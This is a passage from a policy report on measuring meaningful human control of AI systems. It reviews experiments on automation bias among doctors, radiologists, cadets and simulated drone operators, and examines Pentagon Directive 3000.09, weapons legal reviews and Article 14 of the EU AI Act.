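Participants made all sixteen decisions when they worked alone and none under delegation. If feeling in control depended on actual control, their ratings of how in control they felt should have differed widely between those two rounds. But differences as large as those found across the four rounds would arise by chance about one time in ten if the design had no effect. The analysis covered only 19 people and could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it does not prove that people feel equally in control whatever their role.

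The choice of questions may explain the result better. Participants rated how hard it was to keep an overview of patients and beds, how much time pressure they felt, whether they had decided appropriately for most patients, and whether care had ended up well distributed. The questions on overview and time pressure relate to information and time, two of the six conditions for control. None of the four questions is about the power to direct or stop the agent. A participant who has handed every patient over to the agent has little reason to feel rushed, yet that rating would count as a sign of control. Van den Bosch and colleagues recognise a similar flaw in the question about distribution, since a participant with no influence over the agent might still approve of what it did.

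Other answers did not fit the ratings well either. Participants reported a fairly good overview and little time pressure, but they found the task difficult, and some told the experimenter they worried about whether they had done the right thing. In the drone-crash experiment described earlier, people's answers did vary with whether they had a meaningful choice, so questions about a specific decision may work better than general ones about how the task went. The TNO researchers similarly suggest that future studies reconstruct the situation, have the participant take the decision again, and interview them about it.

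When a military operator or caseworker complains that they had no time or could not follow what the system was doing, they identify a specific condition that an investigator can check. This makes the complaint more informative than a statement that they felt in control.

### What a simulation without real stakes can show

Several participants described some of their choices as oppressive, and the pandemic outside the laboratory probably made the task more vivid. But the patients were not real, and participants did not have to face a family, a complaint or a court. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. The researchers suggest that trained medical staff might control the agent better than laypeople did, but a doctor near the end of a long shift, with a manager asking for empty beds, might control it worse. Four rounds of sixteen patients are also too few to show much about what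 happens after months with an agent that is usually right.

A simulation is much better at comparing designs. The TNO team could give people similar sets of patients and the same number of beds in every round, which no real hospital could arrange. Advice and sharing led to better compliance and more simulated survivors than delegation did, which is reasonable evidence about those three ways of using that particular agent. The survival figures come from a health model for which the researchers claim no medical validity. A hospital could not use these results to state how much control its own staff have.

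The researchers warned participants that the agent's advice might be wrong, but did not report how often they caught bad advice. Good results in the advice round could therefore mean that participants used the agent critically or that they simply did what it recommended.

### Military proposals

Much of the comparable military work proposes what to measure without measuring it. Boardman and Butcher, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, wrote a 2019 NATO workshop paper on keeping human control of AI-enabled systems. Van den Bosch and colleagues count it among several works that propose properties an evaluator could test for, and present their own experiment as an attempt to take such proposals further.

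*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) offers a more detailed proposal, describing five ways of controlling a military system and what each requires of the people involved. Van Diggelen also worked on the triage experiment.

| Pattern | What the people need | Example |
|---|---|---|
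| One person controls the system in real time | An accurate picture of its surroundings and activity | A small reconnaissance drone |
| A team controls it in real time | A complete picture between them, even if each member has only part | The Reaper, a remotely piloted armed aircraft |
| A person gives precise instructions beforehand | The ability to foresee the situations it will meet | The Harpy, a munition that searches for a specified type of radar for up to two hours and attacks it |
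| A person sets a goal beforehand | The same foresight, plus an understanding of how the system turns goals into actions | A fictional small drone that hunts a person from a photograph of their face |
| Human and machine work as a team | Justified trust in the machine as a team member | Soldiers and robots searching a house together, which the paper considers beyond current technology |

The paper contains no measurements. It treats the Reaper as under meaningful control because its pilot and sensor operator sit together, the video is sharp and the satellite link is reliable. For the Harpy, it cites the two-hour limit and says the weapon is not meant for unpredictable places such as cities. These are good reasons to think control is possible, but they do not show what any crew or operator knew during a mission. The fictional drone fails the paper's standard because its operator could hardly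 predict what it would do if the target stood among bystanders or resembled somebody else.

The patterns are still useful because each includes something an evaluator could test. For the Harpy, testers could ask operators before an exercise to predict which objects the weapon will meet and how it will respond, then compare the predictions with what happens. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that much less is known about this kind of foresight than about awareness of a current situation, and that more research is needed to establish how to assess it.

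Their standard also has the awkward consequence that an operator cannot be certain at launch of being in control. In one of their examples, an operator tells a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids sacred buildings. If the drone then comes upon a funeral procession that nobody foresaw, they would say that control may have been lost. A military that claims control of a weapon needs a record of how accurate its operators' predictions have been in similar conditions, which a signed launch order cannot provide.

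### Scores and simulators for vehicles

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have studied the same problem in automated vehicles. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, uses work in defence, driving and healthcare to propose a general framework for any autonomous system. It covers people with direct or indirect influence over the machine, from a driver to a vehicle designer or regulator. Calvert criticises an earlier framework for autonomous weapons for considering only the operator, when many other people can influence what a weapon does. Including these people makes it easier to say whose control an organisation is claiming, but the framework synthesises existing ideas and does not measure anyone's control.

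Calvert also describes an earlier model, which he helped develop, that produces a score. Analysts break a driving system into its components, including the driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment, and estimate how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. The score could help compare two designs before anyone builds them. But it describes the control that people could have, which they may not exercise, for example if the driver is asleep.

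The Delft work that did take measurements is Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*. Suryana studied the experiences of people who use partially automated cars, then ran a driving-simulator experiment that compared drivers' perceptions of control with recorded behaviour. The recordings captured some aspects of tracking during particular events on the road. They could not establish tracing, because behaviour alone does not show whether a driver understood enough to be held responsible for what the car did.

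Suryana therefore recommends combining behavioural data with people's own accounts, although the TNO results show how easily a questionnaire can fail to measure what it is meant to. One of the propositions he submitted for debate with his dissertation is that drivers of automated cars will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially dangerous. If he is right, a simulator is a poor way to measure how responsible drivers feel on a real road, because nobody can get hurt in it.

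## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

Other researchers have designed experiments to count how often people catch a machine's bad advice, a figure the Dutch triage study did not report. The researchers establish which of the machine's outputs are wrong, let participants overrule them, and record what they do. Since participants have that authority and their decisions take effect, the results mainly show whether people can spot an error and are willing to act on it.

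The results vary widely. In one experiment, military cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer about 8% of the time. In another, inexperienced radiologists misjudged about 80% of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers set up the task.

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The experiments below measure errors of commission.

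### Doctors working with language models

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested doctors who had help from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what these models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional reference sources. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

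*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. First-choice diagnoses were correct 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

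These scores cover all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, physicians given the flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors. It is harder to say how much of that gap was harm from the bad advice, because the comparison group had good advice rather than none. A physician who ignored a bad recommendation and worked alone would also tend to score lower than a colleague with a good one.

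Researchers in Spain found a way to separate the two effects. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The cases came from a pool of 40 chosen for their difficulty. An AI assistant followed each conversation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of the consultations. In the rest it ran in the background, so the researchers could check how often doctors made the same mistake as the assistant without seeing its suggestions.

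When the assistant was wrong, 55.8% of first diagnoses by doctors who had seen its suggestions matched its error, compared with 38.8% by doctors who had not. The 17-point difference is an estimate of the assistant's influence, but the sample was small and the result is compatible with no influence. Some cases mislead both doctors and machines, as the 38.8% shows, so counting every agreement with a wrong output as automation bias would exaggerate the problem.

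The assistant also made doctors more accurate overall. Their three best guesses included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. However, the doctors working without it could not look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in everyday practice. One author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a larger experiment, a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect recommendations reduced their accuracy to significantly below baseline.

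### The mammogram experiment

Concern about automation bias in medicine predates language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced the best-known figures on radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images, after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a newly developed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

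| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. The senior radiologists did better than the others when the suggestions were wrong, but even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Like the Pakistani trial, this experiment compares good advice with bad, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done alone. It also used no real AI product, only suggestions that the radiologists believed came from one.

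### Simulated drone strikes

An alarming military result comes from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images in succession, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed half the time, and participants did not know that its responses were random.

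The researchers ran the experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and then with 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. Because there were only two possible answers, the robot was wrong whenever it contradicted a correct participant, which was the case in roughly two-thirds of its disagreements. Participants deferred to it even though it had told them it was fallible and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Whether the robot looked human made little difference.

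Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people tend strongly to overtrust unreliable AI in such decisions. Their results support this, but participants also had little chance to discover that the robot was unreliable. They rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100, and nobody told them which answers had been right. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Once the symbol was gone, participants had nothing left to check, so it was reasonable to defer to a partner that seemed more competent.

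The experiment is therefore good evidence about operators who are allowed to refuse a recommendation but lack the information to judge it, and much weaker evidence about operators who can look at the target again. The researchers did not intend the task to resemble real target identification, and they recommend testing people with military, police or emergency medical experience.

### Civilians and cadets identifying aircraft

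In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave people a task in which they could check some of the advice they received. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of the real rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own answer.

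Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20% of the time, those with somewhat more switched 25% of the time, and those with the most switched 16% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. But switching to correct advice is an improvement, so these rates show how much people relied on the AI, not how often they missed its mistakes. Many participants would also have struggled to catch mistakes. Even in the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, hardly better than guessing.

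A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), counted switches to wrong advice separately. It repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. These figures are adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

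Both figures leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch. In the practice rounds, cadets got 77% of answers right and the civilian comparison group got 52%. If both groups did as well in the real rounds, cadets gave up about one correct answer in nine when the AI contradicted them, and civilians about one in three. These estimates are rough because the real rounds were harder, but they make the cadets' advantage look larger.

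Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI probably explain the cadets' advantage, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets may also have been better at identifying aircraft. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the survey three years later than the civilians, when AI was more familiar. They were more sceptical of AI too. More of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people, while the reverse was true of the civilians.

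The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That comparison is doubtful because the number of rounds analysed matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who kept their answer in those rounds were not rejecting the AI's advice.

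Cadets are not serving officers, and Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

People may resist a machine more when the question is moral. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, found that participants often doubted whether a robot could understand morality. None mentioned following its advice blindly. However, participants were reporting their own reasons, and someone who had simply deferred to the robot might not say so.

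### Explanations

If people miss errors because they cannot see how the machine reached its answer, an explanation should help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possibilities with reasons, or with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong in 20% to 35% of cases, depending on the format.

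Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, while the other formats did not significantly improve accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses offer little support for this.

| Format of the advice | Wrong leading diagnoses that radiologists followed |
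|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. Part of the gain in accuracy probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a brief answer. When the researchers adjusted for this, they still found a benefit from the step-by-step format. But they found no significant benefit among cases where all formats were equally right or equally wrong.

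The ranked list is the more worrying result. Doctors followed a wrong first choice far more often with it than with the other formats, even though they routinely work through lists of possible diagnoses and seeing alternatives might be expected to make them doubt the first one. The group with ranked lists was still slightly more accurate on average than the group working alone, so a hospital that tested only whether the software improved average accuracy would have missed the problem.

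### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another proposed remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Both the drone and the aircraft experiments did this, and participants still gave up many correct answers. The method does help auditors, because it records the reviewer's initial answer. If a caseworker enters "grant", sees a recommendation to refuse and changes the answer, the file shows that the software pushed the decision towards refusal.

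Making people think harder about the advice may work better than just asking for an early answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals. They suggest requiring a period of thought before the recommendation appears, or showing it only on request. Showing it only on request may not be enough, since physicians in the Pakistani trial could choose whether to consult ChatGPT and its errors still lowered their scores.

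A first answer is also less independent if the reviewer has already learned from the machine. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a series of three experiments from 2023, found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. They even applied the bias to images that favoured neither answer. A radiologist who has used the same software for years may therefore make some of its mistakes even when reading a scan without it.

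### Training and warnings

The evidence on training is weak because the main studies did not assign it at random. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that the course did not fully protect them from the machine's errors, but they might have done worse without it. The cadets, who had received AI instruction, did better than civilians, but the two groups also differed in many other ways.

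General warnings have had little visible effect. The robot in the drone experiment told participants that it could make mistakes, and they deferred to it anyway. In the aircraft experiment, the researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for a tested adviser, while the comparison group of civilians made almost no distinction. The cadets' greater trust in tested advisers was sensible, but the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description, so the description could not help them tell which recommendations to reject.

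Warning people about a particular recommendation is more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Some physicians saw only the recommendations. The others were also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light symbol beside each recommendation. The ratings averaged the output of three language models from different families.

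The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the clearest evidence here that a remedy can work with a recent model. The trial cannot show which part of the remedy helped, because physicians received both parts together. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error. They may detect deliberate errors more easily than natural mistakes that several language models share. If they miss a shared mistake, a green light could make a physician less careful.

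### Why the results differ

Participants' tasks and the information they had differed greatly between experiments. The last column of this table mixes several measures, so readers cannot use it to rank the groups by how well they caught errors.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Wrong advice | Could they check it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Laboratory and online participants | Random | No, only from memory | Reversed 58% and 67% of answers the robot disputed |
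| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and young civilians | About half | Yes, in easier rounds | Switched to wrong advice 8% and 18% of the time |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | 30% | Yes, from the mammogram | Gave a wrong rating for 55% to 80% of images with wrong advice |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | 20% to 35% | Yes, from the scan and description | Followed 25% to 80% of wrong diagnoses, depending on format |
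| Cusacovich and colleagues | Family doctors | Varied with the consultation | Partly, by questioning and examining the patient | Matched 56% of errors they saw and 39% of those they did not |

People seem much more able to catch a machine's errors when they have independent information to check its answer against. Participants in the drone experiment had only a fading memory of what they had seen, while the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. The review of AI in medical education likewise reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Participants in the drone experiment who stood by their answer had also been more confident in it initially, rating their confidence at 66 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave way.

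People also need the expertise to interpret the information on screen. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had every image in front of them and still followed many wrong suggestions. The most experienced did best, probably because they were better able to interpret the images. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar pattern among 20 radiology residents, with much lower odds of automation bias at the higher of two training levels. That study used written descriptions instead of images, and its sample is too small to show how large the advantage is.

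How often the machine gives wrong advice also affects the results. In most of these experiments it was wrong in a fifth to a half of cases, far more often than most organisations would tolerate. Frequent errors can put people on their guard if they can recognise some of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with those whose accuracy varied. As with rare targets, reviewers of an accurate system may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors than these experiments indicate.

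The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds when the adviser was an AI, but those rounds differed from the others in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was hidden. The Pakistani physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

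*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of design workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with more selective approaches, such as concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops did not test whether these approaches catch more errors.

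### From experiments to real work

Real work has safeguards that most experiments leave out. A family doctor who suspects the wrong disease can order a blood test or ask the patient to come back, whereas the Spanish consultations ended before any laboratory tests. A professional who knows a system well may also have learned where it fails. But participants in an experiment can usually overrule the machine without annoying a manager or falling behind on a target, and they may be more alert because they know researchers are watching. It is therefore unclear whether people would catch more or fewer errors at work.

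*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary clinical care that looked for signs of doctors copying a chatbot. It compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell them apart, and the paper treats this as compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the notes could also look alike because the chatbot usually suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. The comparison cannot show what they would have done with a wrong suggestion.

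An organisation therefore cannot apply a detection rate from one of these experiments to its own staff. The Spitzer results show that even the layout of the advice can change how often the same profession follows a wrong answer. In other settings too, trained people with the authority to refuse and the evidence in front of them may still accept a large share of a machine's errors. An insurer or army that says its reviewers do better would need to test them on its own system.

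The experiments are least informative about people who supervise a system that acts on its own. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to correct an answer without first receiving advice. The doctors also had a specific case to diagnose. Someone supervising an autonomous weapon or a software agent may go hours without seeing anything that requires a decision, and has to notice a mistake without being asked to look for one.

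## Tests and legal reviews before a system is used

Armed forces and companies often have to check a system before they use or sell it. That would be a good time to test whether their own people catch its errors. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the EU's AI Act are among the most detailed published rules for such checks. Both require designs that let people exercise control, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that those people must catch.

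### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the latest published version of Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it does not define "appropriate". Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official whose office received requests for review, as saying that the directive prohibits no particular weapon but "lays out requirements". Horowitz also co-authored the aircraft-identification experiment described earlier.

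The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. Under this definition, a weapon that searches for a type of radar, such as the Harpy, is autonomous.

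Both kinds of system must go through realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. They must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot, they must break it off or ask the operator for more input. The display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Developers must retest the software after changing it to make sure the safety features still work.

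Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The officials first check that the design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment. Before fielding, they check that the interface, tactics and training "have been demonstrated" to allow it.

The Pentagon's directive requires some evidence about human control but leaves open what kind. It tells officials to set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the autonomous functions. For operators, it requires a certificate of suitable training. The directive also counts human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure, and trials are supposed to show that failures are rare and limited. On a stricter reading, then, a trial would be incomplete if it ignored how often operators fail to notice that a target is wrong.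 But a programme office could also claim to comply by showing that trained operators understood the display and could switch the weapon off.

Outsiders cannot tell which interpretation the reviewers follow. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. Its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still "largely unforthcoming" on the subject.

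### Exemptions and targeting software

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects and not people;
- weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions;
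- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. As worded, the waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality.

Software that only recommends targets is harder to classify. If it is part of a weapon system and an operator still selects each target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs testing but no senior review. If the department treats the software as a separate information system, the directive does not apply, because it covers only weapon systems. In either case, the directive does not require senior officials to check whether the people approving the software's recommendations can spot a bad one.

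This matters more as such software spreads. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a formal programme in March 2026. The paper argues that officials still apply the directive mainly to drones and munitions, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should extend to software that directs them. But its proposed definition covers only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it would still exclude software whose recommendations a person must approve, however quickly that person approves them.

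### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later, worried that the Pentagon might shorten testing. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by decision support systems' recommendations. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

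The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to define more precisely what human judgment requires. Its draft of the annual defence policy law would write the review process into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to allow supervision and termination, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A central register would collect failures and near misses. These provisions would help with authority, information and records, but they set no standard for how well operators must perform. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that Congress was still negotiating the final law in November.

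The human role that needs testing may change. An unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the department moves from human approval to monitoring, it will need new tests, because noticing that a system has started something wrong is a different task from judging a recommendation.

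### Legal reviews of weapons

In a weapons review, a state checks that a new weapon can be used lawfully before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Each state runs its own reviews, usually through lawyers in the defence ministry or armed forces, who consult engineers and doctors. The protocol does not create an international body to check the results or require states to publish them, and few states do.

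The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Directive 3000.09 requires military departments and defense agencies to obtain legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. For those that need senior approval, lawyers complete a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding.

Legal reviews assess whether a weapon can be used lawfully. This is a separate question from whether people control it, but the two overlap when lawful use depends on a person. For example, if a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians and an operator is supposed to make that distinction, the lawyers need evidence that operators succeed in the time they will have. A review that assumes the operator is competent adds no evidence of human control.

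In a September 2026 memorandum, Hegseth moved to speed up reviews of counter-drone weapons. It said that lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to a Pentagon announcement that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer appears to have reprinted. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a corrected version dated 5 November removed references to a deputy general counsel. Completed reviews now reach the Pentagon's General Counsel through the legal adviser of the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. A footnote explaining the correction mentions no change to the 10-day target, so it presumably still stands.

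Ten days may be enough if the information includes good trials with operators, but if those trials are missing, lawyers will have little time to ask for them. The memorandum also makes refusal harder. Under the corrected version, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The September version required a signed explanation for every rejected request, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reported. Sterz and colleagues warned that a similar rule for overrides can lead reviewers to accept doubtful outputs, and this one could affect approving officials in the same way.

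There is a good case for fast approval, because drones have repeatedly flown over American bases and delays leave people there unprotected. The memorandum does not change the rules on using the weapons. But supervised weapons that defend bases against drones can be exempt from the senior review, which leaves the legal and safety reviews among the few remaining checks on them.

### The Pentagon's testers

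In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's digital and AI office has a separate framework for testing how people work with such systems, including usability, workload and trust. Testers should measure these, but ratings of usability and trust alone would have the same weakness as the questionnaires in the Dutch triage study, because an operator may find a system pleasant and trustworthy while missing its errors.

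The test office has lost much of its capacity to check this work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30. The number had recovered to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarises an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog. The list of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programmes left because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. Remaining staff told the GAO that they now covered more weapons, often outside their own field. The GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but did not confirm a case of this.

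The size of the list matters because the directive assigns the office to evaluate only the systems it oversees. A weapon taken off the list still needs testing, but the military service that wants it then has more say over whether the results are good enough.

The public can also see less, because the office has put its annual reports, including old ones, behind a login that requires a Pentagon-issued card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to profile American vulnerabilities from the reports. That is a reasonable concern about details such as which decoys fool an operator, but a weaker reason to withhold whether anyone tested the operators at all.

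### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act does not apply to systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It classes some civilian systems as high-risk, such as software for hiring or for deciding on public benefits. For these systems, Article 14 sets duties for the provider, which is the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market. The Act calls the organisation that uses the system the deployer.

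| Clause | What it requires | Conditions of control it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | A design, including the interface, that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | All, in general terms |
| 14(2) | Oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | Effect on the outcome |
| 14(3) | Measures suited to the risk, autonomy and context, which the provider builds in or specifies for the deployer to carry out | Depends on the measures |
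| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Information, skill |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Skill |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Information, skill |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Authority |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene, or stop the system safely | Authority, effect on the outcome |
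| 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum uses | Skill, authority |

None of these clauses specifies how much time an overseer must have for each decision. Article 26 separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that gives each caseworker two minutes per file might fail to provide that support, but the Act sets no minimum time to check against.

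Article 14 mostly concerns the means of oversight. The provider must "enable" overseers to do the things listed in its fourth paragraph, and might seem to do so by supplying a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button. General warnings had little visible effect in the experiments on drones and aircraft, so a provider could take the step on automation bias in clause 14(4)(b) without making overseers any better at catching errors.

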